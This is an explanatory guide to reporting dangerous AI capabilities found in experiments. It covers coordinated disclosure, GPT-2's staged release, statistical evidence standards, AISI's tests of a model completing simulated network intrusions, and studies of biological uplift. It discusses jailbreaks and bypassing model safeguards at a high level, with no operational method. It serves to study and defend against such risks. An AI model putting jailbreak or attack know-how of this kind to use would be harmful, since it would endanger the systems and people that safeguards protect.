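# How to report a demonstrated AI capability threat: disclosure, legal claims and the wording of conclusions

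## What a demonstrated capability threat is and why it needs its own disclosure rules

A demonstrated capability threat is something dangerous that an experiment has shown an AI system can do under stated conditions. For example, a research team might show that a protein-design model can redesign a toxin so that screening software misses it, or that a language model can complete a simulated attack on a computer network. The finder is the person or team that discovers and reports the threat. A defender is anyone able to reduce the danger, such as an AI developer, a software maintainer, a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA, or a government agency.

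The conditions of a demonstration are part of the finding, including which model the finder used, with what tools and safeguards, how much a human helped, and what counted as success. Breaking into a simulated network does not show that a model can break into a defended one. A demonstration alone also does not measure uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a harmful task with the AI system than without it. For example, a model can give correct instructions for something dangerous without helping a person who would have succeeded with a textbook.

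Publishing such a finding creates an information hazard, a risk from the spread of true information. Defenders need to know about a threat to prepare for it, but anyone who reads the report also learns that the threat is possible, and sometimes how to carry it out. Software security researchers have faced a similar conflict since the 1980s, and AI researchers have taken much of their disclosure vocabulary from that field.

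### Vulnerabilities, safeguard failures and incidents

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, the oldest coordinating body in software security, defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The term usually refers to a flaw in one product, whose maintainer can change the code. A demonstrated capability threat need not involve a flaw. For example, when a protein-design model produces a working variant of a toxin, it is designing proteins, as its makers built it to do.

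A safeguard failure occurs when a model gives help that it should refuse. The usual cause is a jailbreak, a technique for getting round the model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Safeguard failures and capability threats often turn up in the same experiment, because a finder may need a jailbreak to reach the capability, but they have different remedies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it, though they report that Google thinks such fixes need long-term work across disciplines. Even if Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, the capability remains in the model after the fix, and someone may reach it with another jailbreak or use a comparable model that has no safeguards to get round.

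*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI reporting schemes and a design for a new one, defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. A contained laboratory demonstration comes before any such event, and the paper's closest term for it is "hazard", a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. If a test escapes its closed environment and an AI agent gains access to somebody else's computer, the finder has an incident to report as well as a capability.

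The labels matter because organisations sort reports by them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that vendors treated problems described in traditional security terms as in scope 90% of the time, compared with 45% for harmful or unsafe outputs and 27% for jailbreaks. If a finder sends a capability result to a channel meant for software flaws, the organisation may well close it as out of scope, however serious it is.

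### How software security built coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure means telling defenders privately first and publishing later, on an agreed date or after a deadline. A coordinator is a body that receives reports and passes them to those who can act. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread through the research computers of the early internet. The first coordinator, the Computer Emergency Response Team, was founded in direct response, on 14 November according to Communications of the ACM. DARPA (1988), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced the team a month later and placed its Coordination Center, now CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The agency reasoned that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house to deal with so many kinds of computer and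 network, so the centre would maintain contacts among technical experts, site managers, companies and officials, and act as a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities.

In outline, the process CERT/CC now describes begins when a finder discovers a vulnerability and prepares a report. The finder, or someone acting as reporter, sends it to the vendor, the organisation that makes or maintains the product, and may bring in a coordinator if the vendor does not answer or if many vendors share the problem. Whoever receives the report checks that it is accurate and ranks it against other reports. The vendor then develops a patch or a workaround, and the reporter confirms that it works. During this period, called the embargo, those told about the vulnerability agree not to publish. At the end, one or more of the parties publish an advisory, a public notice of the problem and its remedy,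 and the people who run the software install the fix.

CERT/CC's reason for the delay is that telling the public about a problem without offering a remedy can give attackers an advantage until one is available. But an embargo is more likely to leak as more people join and as the weeks pass, and someone else can find the same flaw in the meantime. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is usually a strong reason to publish sooner. CERT/CC does not claim to have an optimal formula and calls vulnerability disclosure a "wicked problem", one whose requirements are incomplete, contradictory and changing.

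The arrangement has lasted because it keeps a finding private only for a limited time. The vendor gets time to fix the problem, users get the repair, and the finder gets to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as a compromise that researchers and vendors reached after a long struggle, under which no vendor could suppress a finding forever.

### Where the analogy fails

A capability may have no patch. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, raised this objection in February 2019, when the AI company OpenAI withheld a text-generating model and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure, an older name for coordinated disclosure. EFF argued that there was no vendor to notify about convincing fake news, because the weakness lay in society as a whole. It added that responsible disclosure always aims at eventual publication, and that no finite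 delay would reduce the risk because powerful institutions would reproduce the research in the meantime.

That last claim is too strong as a general rule, though it may have been right about fake news. A finite embargo does reduce the danger if it gives a screening company time to update its software, or a hospital time to close the route that a simulated attack used. Its usefulness depends on whether some defender can do something useful before publication, which varies by threat.

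Often no one is responsible for fixing the weakness that a capability exploits. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, gives the example of realistic fake video, which exploits the limits of human eyesight. The finder could warn researchers who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to be such a researcher, so somebody would have to vet the claims. It is also hard to find the right people to warn without announcing that the technology exists, and the announcement may itself be the dangerous part.

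A finding can also have too many owners. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* points out that a flaw in one model may recur in dozens of products built on the same technology, and some jailbreaks work on the models of several competing developers. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations which receive AI flaw reports do not share them with others by default, so the finder has to notify each affected party separately. This differs from ordinary software only in degree, since software coordinators have handled flaws in shared components for years. Published model weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can download and run, are harder to fit into the scheme because a developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies.

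Finally, the defenders may work outside the software industry. When the threat is a redesigned toxin, DNA synthesis companies and public health agencies may be best placed to act, and some of them have never taken part in an embargo. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee concluded in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that machine learning needs its own disclosure framework, and described the reporting of AI harms as largely ad hoc.

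### GPT-2 and the Partnership on AI

AI researchers' first large public argument about how to disclose a capability threat was over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses, including misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI released only a much smaller version and withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights, but said it was not sure the decision was right.

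In May OpenAI called this approach "staged release", which means publishing a family of models gradually, from smaller to larger, so that people can study the effects at each step. The first model had 124 million parameters (117 million by the company's original count). Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model came out in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the larger versions privately with research partners.

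The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research can only continue sustainably if researchers consider how people will misuse what they release. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention, and some proposed that it rename itself "ClosedAI" (Crootof, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*). EFF objected that OpenAI had given journalists access to the model before academics and had published a list of bullet points instead of a risk assessment. Two of the difficulties that Crootof identified still apply. An organisation can overstate a danger to justify secrecy that serves its commercial interests. Also, because researchers can delay publication but can't undo it, caution pushes them towards never publishing, even when the work would do good.

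The staged release did produce evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported a study by the company's partners at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. (A human had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would.) The delay helped less with defence. OpenAI thought a working detector of synthetic text would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. By the time of OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, its own detector detected about 95% of the full model's output, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

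In the same announcement OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That is weak support for the delay, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. By August 2019 it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and several of them had also held back. According to Crootof, the independent programmer Connor Leahy reproduced the full model and planned to publish it, but decided not to in order to help establish a norm of responsible release. The episode is also a poor template for most finders in one respect, because OpenAI owned the model and could choose when to release it, while an outside team that discovers a danger in somebody else's model controls only its own paper.

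The Partnership on AI took up the general question in the same year and worked on it with OpenAI and others. The outcome was Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper with six recommendations addressed to individual researchers, to the leaders of research organisations, and to conferences and journals. They were voluntary. The project's accompanying guidance presents openness as a spectrum and describes several ways of publishing less than everything at once:

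- delayed release, which waits until measures against the harm are in place;
- staged release, on the GPT-2 pattern;
- evented release, which waits for an outside event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work;
- timed release, in which the researcher announces a date in advance and keeps to it.

Timed release is closest to a software embargo, and it addresses EFF's complaint that OpenAI had set no date for releasing the full model. Partnership on AI said that all of these make misuse harder and delay it, but in many cases will not prevent it permanently.

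### The rules that exist

No single binding code governs how finders disclose a demonstrated capability threat. They work under several kinds of rules, which different people wrote for different purposes.

Company policies are the most immediate source of disclosure rules, but they are patchy. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the AI vendors they studied had no public channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI-specific risks. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* commits the company to experimenting with ways for developers to disclose risks to one another, but states that best practice is not yet clear.

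A contract can limit a finder's choices about disclosure more than any policy does. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, forbid participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without consent. A funding contract can instead require disclosure. The Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical team that discovers a serious risk halfway through a project whose funder requires open publication of everything.

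Journals and conferences set their own conditions. In 2012, *Nature* considered redacting parts of a paper on the transmission of avian flu between mammals. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, later began asking authors to discuss the harmful as well as beneficial effects of their work. Some venues require authors to publish all their data, which can conflict with a decision to withhold the dangerous part.

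The law only partly covers demonstrated capability threats. Longpre and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act and the United States' AI Action Plan as early moves towards mandatory incident reporting. But a contained experiment that has harmed nobody is not an incident, so such a requirement may not apply to it.

Custom covers the rest, but machine learning and security, the two fields this work comes from, have conflicting customs. Machine-learning researchers expect one another to share results openly so that others can check and build on them, while security researchers expect anyone who finds a vulnerability to wait to publish until defenders have had a fair chance to act.

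## Establishing what the demonstration shows

Before contacting anyone, a finder needs to know exactly what the experiment has shown. Reports of dangerous capabilities usually make one of four claims, and each needs more evidence than the one above it:

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The system did it once | One verified success |
| Rate | The system does it this often under stated conditions | Repeated runs, with every failure counted |
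| Uplift | People succeed more often with the system than without it | A comparison group that works without the system |
| Risk | The system makes harm in the world more likely | Evidence about attackers, their access to the system and the defences they would face |

A finder does not have to establish all four. Existence alone can be worth reporting, because a defender may want to prepare for an attack that works only occasionally. The common mistake is to gather evidence for one claim and word the conclusion as a stronger one. For example, red teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, can prove that a capability exists. But Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that it cannot by itself show whether access to the model helps non-experts in general.

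A team can avoid this mistake more easily if it chooses its claim before the experiment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to define in advance what they are measuring and to say what the definition leaves out. The definition then limits what they can claim from the results.

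A single success proves that a capability exists, but only if the success is genuine. The agent may have found the answer in a file the testers left behind or exploited a bug in the scoring program, or a tester may have given it a hint. The team should read the full record of the successful run, replay the recorded actions in a clean copy of the environment, and ask someone who did not build the test to check the result against the definition of success.

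### A worked example

Suppose a team builds an agent, a language model that can run commands and act on the results, and gives it ordinary security tools. The team runs the agent 20 times against the same simulated company network, which has no staff or software watching for intruders. The agent completes the intrusion in 4 runs. The team then replaces the model with a script that uses the same tools, and the script completes the intrusion in none of 20 runs.

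Any one of the four successes, once verified, proves existence. The rate is harder to pin down. The observed rate is 20%, but 20 runs is a small sample, and another 20 might have produced two successes or seven. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For k successes in n runs, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

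(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 4 successes in 20 runs, the Wilson range is about 8% to 42%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives about 2% to 38%. For the script's 0 successes in 20 runs, the simpler formula gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the script could never succeed. The Wilson range is 0% to 16%.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the textbook interval behaves erratically and recommended the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives similar advice for tests of language models. In one of its simulations with 100 questions, textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

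A low success rate can still matter if an attacker can try again. At a true rate of 20%, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 89% of the time. At 8%, the bottom of the range, the figure would be about 57%. These calculations assume that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker, which is true in a simulation without alarms but often false elsewhere.

The interval also covers only chance variation between runs, not the difference between this network and another, however many times the team repeats the test. The runs must also be independent. If the script does exactly the same thing every time, its 20 failures provide no more evidence than one.

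To ask whether the model made a difference, the team can use Fisher's exact test. The test starts by assuming that it made none, so that the four successes fell at random among the 40 runs. The chance that all four would land in the 20 runs with the model is then:

(20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.053

A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, in which all four occur in the runs without the model. This doubles the figure, giving a p-value of about 0.11. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not.

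The experiment was too small to settle the question, so the team should not conclude that the model makes no difference. One more success, 5 out of 20 against 0, would have brought the p-value to 0.047, and the observed success rates over 40 runs each would have brought it to about 0.005. If the team does more runs, it has to fix the number in advance, because checking after every run and stopping once the p-value drops below 0.05 will often show a difference that is not there.

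A larger experiment of the same design would still not measure uplift, because neither group of runs involved a person trying to break in. A skilled intruder with the same tools might succeed every time without the model, in which case the model would add nothing. To measure uplift, the team would have to recruit people, let them all use their ordinary tools, and give only some of them the model. So far, the team has proved that the capability exists and made a rough estimate of its success rate.

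### A real case: the 32-step network attack

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack, which AISI built, is called "The Last Ones" and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimated that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours, and said that no model had completed it before.

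Soon afterwards AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. It completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The Wilson intervals overlap a great deal, at about 11% to 60% for the first checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the second. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.37, so the counts alone do not show that the later checkpoint was better. Stronger evidence comes from a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the first checkpoint could not complete and the later one completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

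Ten runs are also a small sample for ruling out a capability. AISI ran some earlier models only five times at the full budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A model that fails all five runs could still have a true success rate of up to 43%, by Wilson's method. So "the first model to complete the attack" accurately describes the test results, but those results are weaker evidence that earlier models could not complete it.

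Counting the steps each model completed gives more information than recording only whether it passed or failed. The first checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It is useful for a defender to know that a model regularly completes most of the steps, even if it has never completed all of them.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, once someone has given it access to the network. AISI wrote that "we cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the simulation had no active defenders, lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and imposed no penalty for actions that would have set off an alert.

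It was equally careful not to conclude from the failure on Cooling Tower that Mythos Preview was bad at attacking operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Cooling Tower imitates such systems, but the first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes before the industrial part, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems. The later checkpoint's success shows why this caution was sensible.

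### Measuring uplift

Few studies have measured uplift well. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reviewed existing studies, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found overly small samples and missing control conditions.

A comparison group can change the conclusion. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, asked people with a little scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks in fictional scenarios. One group had only internet search. Another had a language model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group wrote them. By one measure the model gave expert-level instruction in all four fields, so a finder who looked only at the quality of its answers would have reported a danger in all four. The study confirmed a material improvement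 over search only in the radiological field.

The separate groups also show that uplift can differ between tasks. A model may help someone improve a plan without helping them write one, or the reverse. Because the outcome was a written plan, the study did not directly test whether anyone could have carried it out.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical laboratory work as well as planning. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the best language models of the time. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the laboratory work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model. The team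 registered its main outcome, completion of three core tasks, before the participants started work.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is a null result, meaning the trial did not detect an effect. The models could still have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

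Hong and colleagues attribute the wide range to low success rates in both groups. They had planned for about 19% without the models and 40% with them, but far fewer people succeeded. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5%. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people finished, and they label it post hoc. People with the models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. They succeeded more often at growing cells (69%, compared with 55% of the others), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It is reasonable to lean towards a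 modest benefit, but the trial did not establish one.

The abstract says that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. Whether that is right depends on how one measures the increase. Based on the published counts, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with the models to 7 points higher, so the trial rules out a large increase in the share of novices who succeed. It does not rule out a doubling of that share, because the share is very small and doubling it would add few percentage points. A report should give both the difference in percentage points, for readers worried about the average novice, and the ratio, for readers worried about a large number of people trying.

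The trial is a good example of how to report a null result. It gives the raw counts, the interval and the power, so a reader can make these calculations, and it separates the planned analysis from the later one. Hong and colleagues also warn that their result may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. The team had turned off the safety classifiers that block hazardous requests, and the models dated from mid-2025, with newer ones added towards the end as they came out. Anyone who cites the result in an argument about current models should give the date of the tested models in the same sentence.

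### From capability to risk

Even a well-measured uplift does not show how much more harm to expect. A finder would also need to know who wants to cause harm and is held back mainly by lack of skill, whether those people can get the model or an equivalent, and what would stop them if they tried. Researchers usually leave these questions out of laboratory experiments on purpose. Hong and colleagues, for example, supplied a working laboratory and its materials, which a real novice would have to obtain.

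The argument over Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to judge real-world risk from a demonstrated capability. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* describes sceptics who noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber tests and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is some evidence against the idea that any model at that level causes immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about longer-term risk. Attackers need time to adopt new tools, victims do not always notice or report an intrusion, and the companies' safeguards may have blocked some misuse. AISI notes that capabilities companies now control may become more widely accessible over time.

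Few finders can gather this evidence themselves, and they don't have to. They can describe the capability and list the facts about attackers, access and defences that would make it a risk. An intelligence agency or a security company may already have those facts.

### What a report must state

There is no settled standard for reporting a demonstrated capability threat. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft from the US standards agency NIST, said that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. The most detailed checklist for dangerous capabilities is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups: which threat the test is relevant to, how the testers built and scored it, how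 they drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what they compared it with, and how they interpreted the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for AI companies that report chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. They say it would be fairly easy to extend to other fields such as cybersecurity, but is not sufficient for red teaming or uplift studies. STREAM grades only the reporting, which is meant to let readers find a test's flaws, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the report describes it fully.

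For a finder, the essential items are these:

- **Model version.** The name of the product is not enough, as the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview show. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, began its assessment of GPT-5.5 by saying that it had tested two pre-release checkpoints and giving the dates of its access, 2 to 9 April 2026.
- **Safeguards.** The report should say which were on, which were off and whether the finder tried to get round them. A test with safeguards on may understate what the model can do for someone with a jailbreak. With them off, it shows what the model is capable of but not what an ordinary customer would get.
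- **Tools and budget.** This includes the software around the model, its access to the internet and the amount of computation allowed. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at its limit of 100 million tokens, so a smaller budget would have made the model look weaker.
- **Human help.** Someone may have chosen the target, supplied a password, corrected a mistake or restarted a stuck run. AISI says that its testers explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network.
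- **Attempts and failures.** The report should count every run, including those that the team abandoned. If the team in the worked example had also made 60 failed runs with the same set-up and left them out, its true result would be 4 out of 80, or 5%, with an interval from 2% to 12%. When a team adjusts its prompts as it goes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks it to record each change, the reason for it and its effect.
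- **Scoring.** Readers need to know what counted as success, who or what judged it, and whether the definition changed. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for one of their tasks after the trial had ended. They say so, and add that they did it before they knew which participants had used the models.

Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave them out of the public version if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms this in the report.

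STREAM also calls for reports to state what result would have changed the conclusion, and whether the testers wrote this down in advance. In a made-up example, the testers declare beforehand that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skills, while a higher score would only lead to further tests. This approach suits capability threats because a single test is often much better at ruling out a danger than at confirming it, or vice versa.

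### Choosing the words

The verb in a conclusion often determines what readers think was shown. The past tense reports an event, as in "the agent completed the intrusion in 4 of 20 runs". "Can" claims a general ability. One verified success justifies "can" as long as the sentence includes the conditions, as in "the agent can complete this simulated intrusion". "The agent can break into company networks" omits those conditions and is a far larger claim.

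"Could" is the least reliable of the three because it has two meanings. When AISI reported observing that Mythos Preview "could execute multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks", it meant that the model had been able to do so. In "criminals could use this model to attack hospitals", "could" introduces a guess. A finder can avoid the confusion by writing "completed" for what happened and "we do not know whether" for what the experiment left open. Verbs such as "helps", "enables" and "allows" also need care because they implicitly assert uplift.

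Qualifications disappear quickly once other people retell a result. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* put in its headline a word that AISI's post does not contain, and the headline had no room for the weak defences. A finder cannot prevent this, but can make it less likely by putting the main condition in the same sentence as the result. AISI does this with its estimates of how long a task a model can complete. Its model sentence names the test set-up, the token budget, the model, the success rate and the time that human experts would need, and then limits the estimate to tasks similar to those in the test. A summary of the worked example in the same style might read:

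> In a simulated company network with no active defenders, the agent completed the intrusion in 4 of 20 runs (20%; 95% interval 8% to 42%). The same tools without the model completed it in 0 of 20. We did not test whether the agent helps a human attacker, or whether it works against a defended network.

Conclusions about the future need a different vocabulary, because no one can count runs that have not happened yet. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, defines its probability words in its 2010 guidance to authors. US intelligence agencies use the definitions in Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of standards for analysts.

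| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

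The same word can mean different things on the two scales. A US intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while the IPCC would call it "about as likely as not". A report that uses either scale should therefore print the percentage range beside each term, especially if scientists and security officials will both read it.

Both bodies also separate probability from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. An analyst can judge an attack 70% likely from years of data or from a single rumour. The US directive forbids analysts from stating a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, so that readers do not confuse the two.

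These scales suit forecasts, such as whether criminals will use a technique within a year, but not measured rates, which are clearer as a count with its interval. On the US scale, the worked example's 20% falls on the border between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Either term would reassure a reader about an attack that would probably succeed at least once in ten attempts.

Using a scale does not make a forecast accurate. Before Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of novices with language models would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. A finder who gives a probability should say who made the judgement, what evidence they used and whether anyone on the team disagreed.

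## Choosing whom to tell first

Once a finder knows what an experiment has shown, they need to decide whom to tell before the public. They should first identify who can reduce the danger, then decide how much detail each of them needs, and then check whether any of them has a duty or an interest that could stop the report from going further.

Different organizations can reduce the danger in different ways. An AI developer can strengthen a model's safeguards, restrict who uses it, or search its records for signs of misuse. A DNA synthesis company can change how it screens orders. Governments can test a model using classified knowledge that companies lack, and can ask or compel others to act. If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer can do much less, so the people who protect the likely targets become more important.

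Few of these people need the full record of the experiment, and only those who must reproduce the result or build a fix need the method. Someone who defends a company network needs to know what an attack would look like, but not the instructions the finder gave the agent. In the first message, the finder can sensibly state the result and its conditions, leave out the method, and ask for a named contact and a secure way to send more. Leaving out the method also protects the finder if the address turns out to be a shared inbox. A finder who writes to a public agency should also ask whether someone could later obtain the report through a freedom-of-information request.

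Even a well-meaning recipient may have reasons to keep a report to itself. A developer may fear embarrassment or a lawsuit, and a government agency that carries out cyberattacks might prefer to keep a new method secret. A simple precaution is to tell two independent parties, usually the developer and a public body, at about the same time. If one ignores the report, the other can still act on it.

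### A plan for capability reports

Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, a plan published in June 2024, applies this idea to AI in the United States. It draws on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It defines dual-use capabilities as high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as automating cyberattacks or helping non-experts make biological weapons. Many of the experts thought existing definitions, including this one, were too vague.

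A report would move through the system as follows:

1. A finder discovers the capability. This could be the developer's own staff, a contractor, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder reports it to the developer and to a coordinator, preferably an office in the US government that can offer legal protection to people who report.
3. The coordinator works out what kind of threat the report describes and how urgent it is, then sends it to the agency that leads on that threat. For cyberattacks, the plan suggests the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and for biological weapons the Department of Health and Human Services.
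4. The lead agency checks the finding and works on a response with other agencies, companies and researchers. A threat of hundreds of deaths would go to the President and the National Security Council.
5. The defenders put countermeasures in place, ideally before the public learns of the capability.

The delay helps only if attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get a system that has it. The plan therefore works best before a model is released. It helps less when a finder discovers the capability in a product that millions of people already use, although even then attackers may not have noticed it.

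The plan's second appendix lists what a report should contain, including the name and address of the developer or evaluator, the model's identity, a sensitivity marking, and a full account of the tests and their results. It also lists current and planned safety measures and details of the computing power used to train the model, including who supplied it and where. A report should leave out the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning techniques, because these are trade secrets that a thief could use to build a competing system. Some of the report's contents, such as the testers' names, need not go beyond the coordinator or the lead agency.

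This list suits a developer reporting on its own model. An outside finder will rarely know how much computing power went into training, but can identify the model, describe the tests and mark the report's sensitivity. Although the appendix does not list this, the finder should also say who else knows about the result, because a coordinator will act faster if the finding is about to become public.

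Two invented scenarios show how the plan is supposed to work. In one, an AI company tests a model partway through training and discovers that it has become much better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which informs CISA. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens its security. Over the following year, federal agencies and the company use the model to find vulnerabilities so that the owners of the affected systems can patch them. When a hostile country later builds a similar model and tries to attack, it achieves very little.

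In the other scenario, academic researchers test an AI tool for biological design before its release. They discover that it could help someone design dangerous pathogens and get past DNA screening that looks only for similarity to known threats. According to forecasts, many other groups could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. The researchers tell the company, which may be legally required to inform the coordinator. If the company does not, the researchers can tell the coordinator themselves through a whistleblowing channel. A government laboratory then confirms the finding. The longer-term measures include checks on who uses the tool, screening that does not rely only on similarity, and signed certificates that would show a synthesis company what the designer had asked the tool to make.

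The cyber scenario is more optimistic than the biological one. It assumes that the company promptly reports its own model, no rival catches up for a year, and the owners of thousands of systems install the patches. In the biological scenario, defenders have no simple patch, so they have to build new screening methods while other developers catch up. That scenario is also closer to most outside finders' position, because its researchers depend on a company that might not pass on their report.

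### What exists today

Under the plan, the US Congress would create the coordinator, with a staff of 15 and a budget of about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. The plan was meant to strengthen an existing rule that required some developers to report test results to the Department of Commerce. That rule came from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

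The United States has since created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, but it handles reports of software vulnerabilities rather than AI capability threats. Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and by July the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with companies. AI systems are finding a growing number of vulnerabilities, and Gold Eagle is meant to check them, remove duplicates and get the most urgent fixes to the people who need them.

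Gold Eagle therefore covers the flaws that an AI system discovers but not the system's ability to discover them. The government has published little about Gold Eagle, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, and everything it has published concerns finding and patching flaws. In principle, a capability report might still fit the law that allows CISA to receive vulnerability reports. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* explains that the law counts any attribute of software that could help defeat a security control as a security vulnerability, and an AI model is software.

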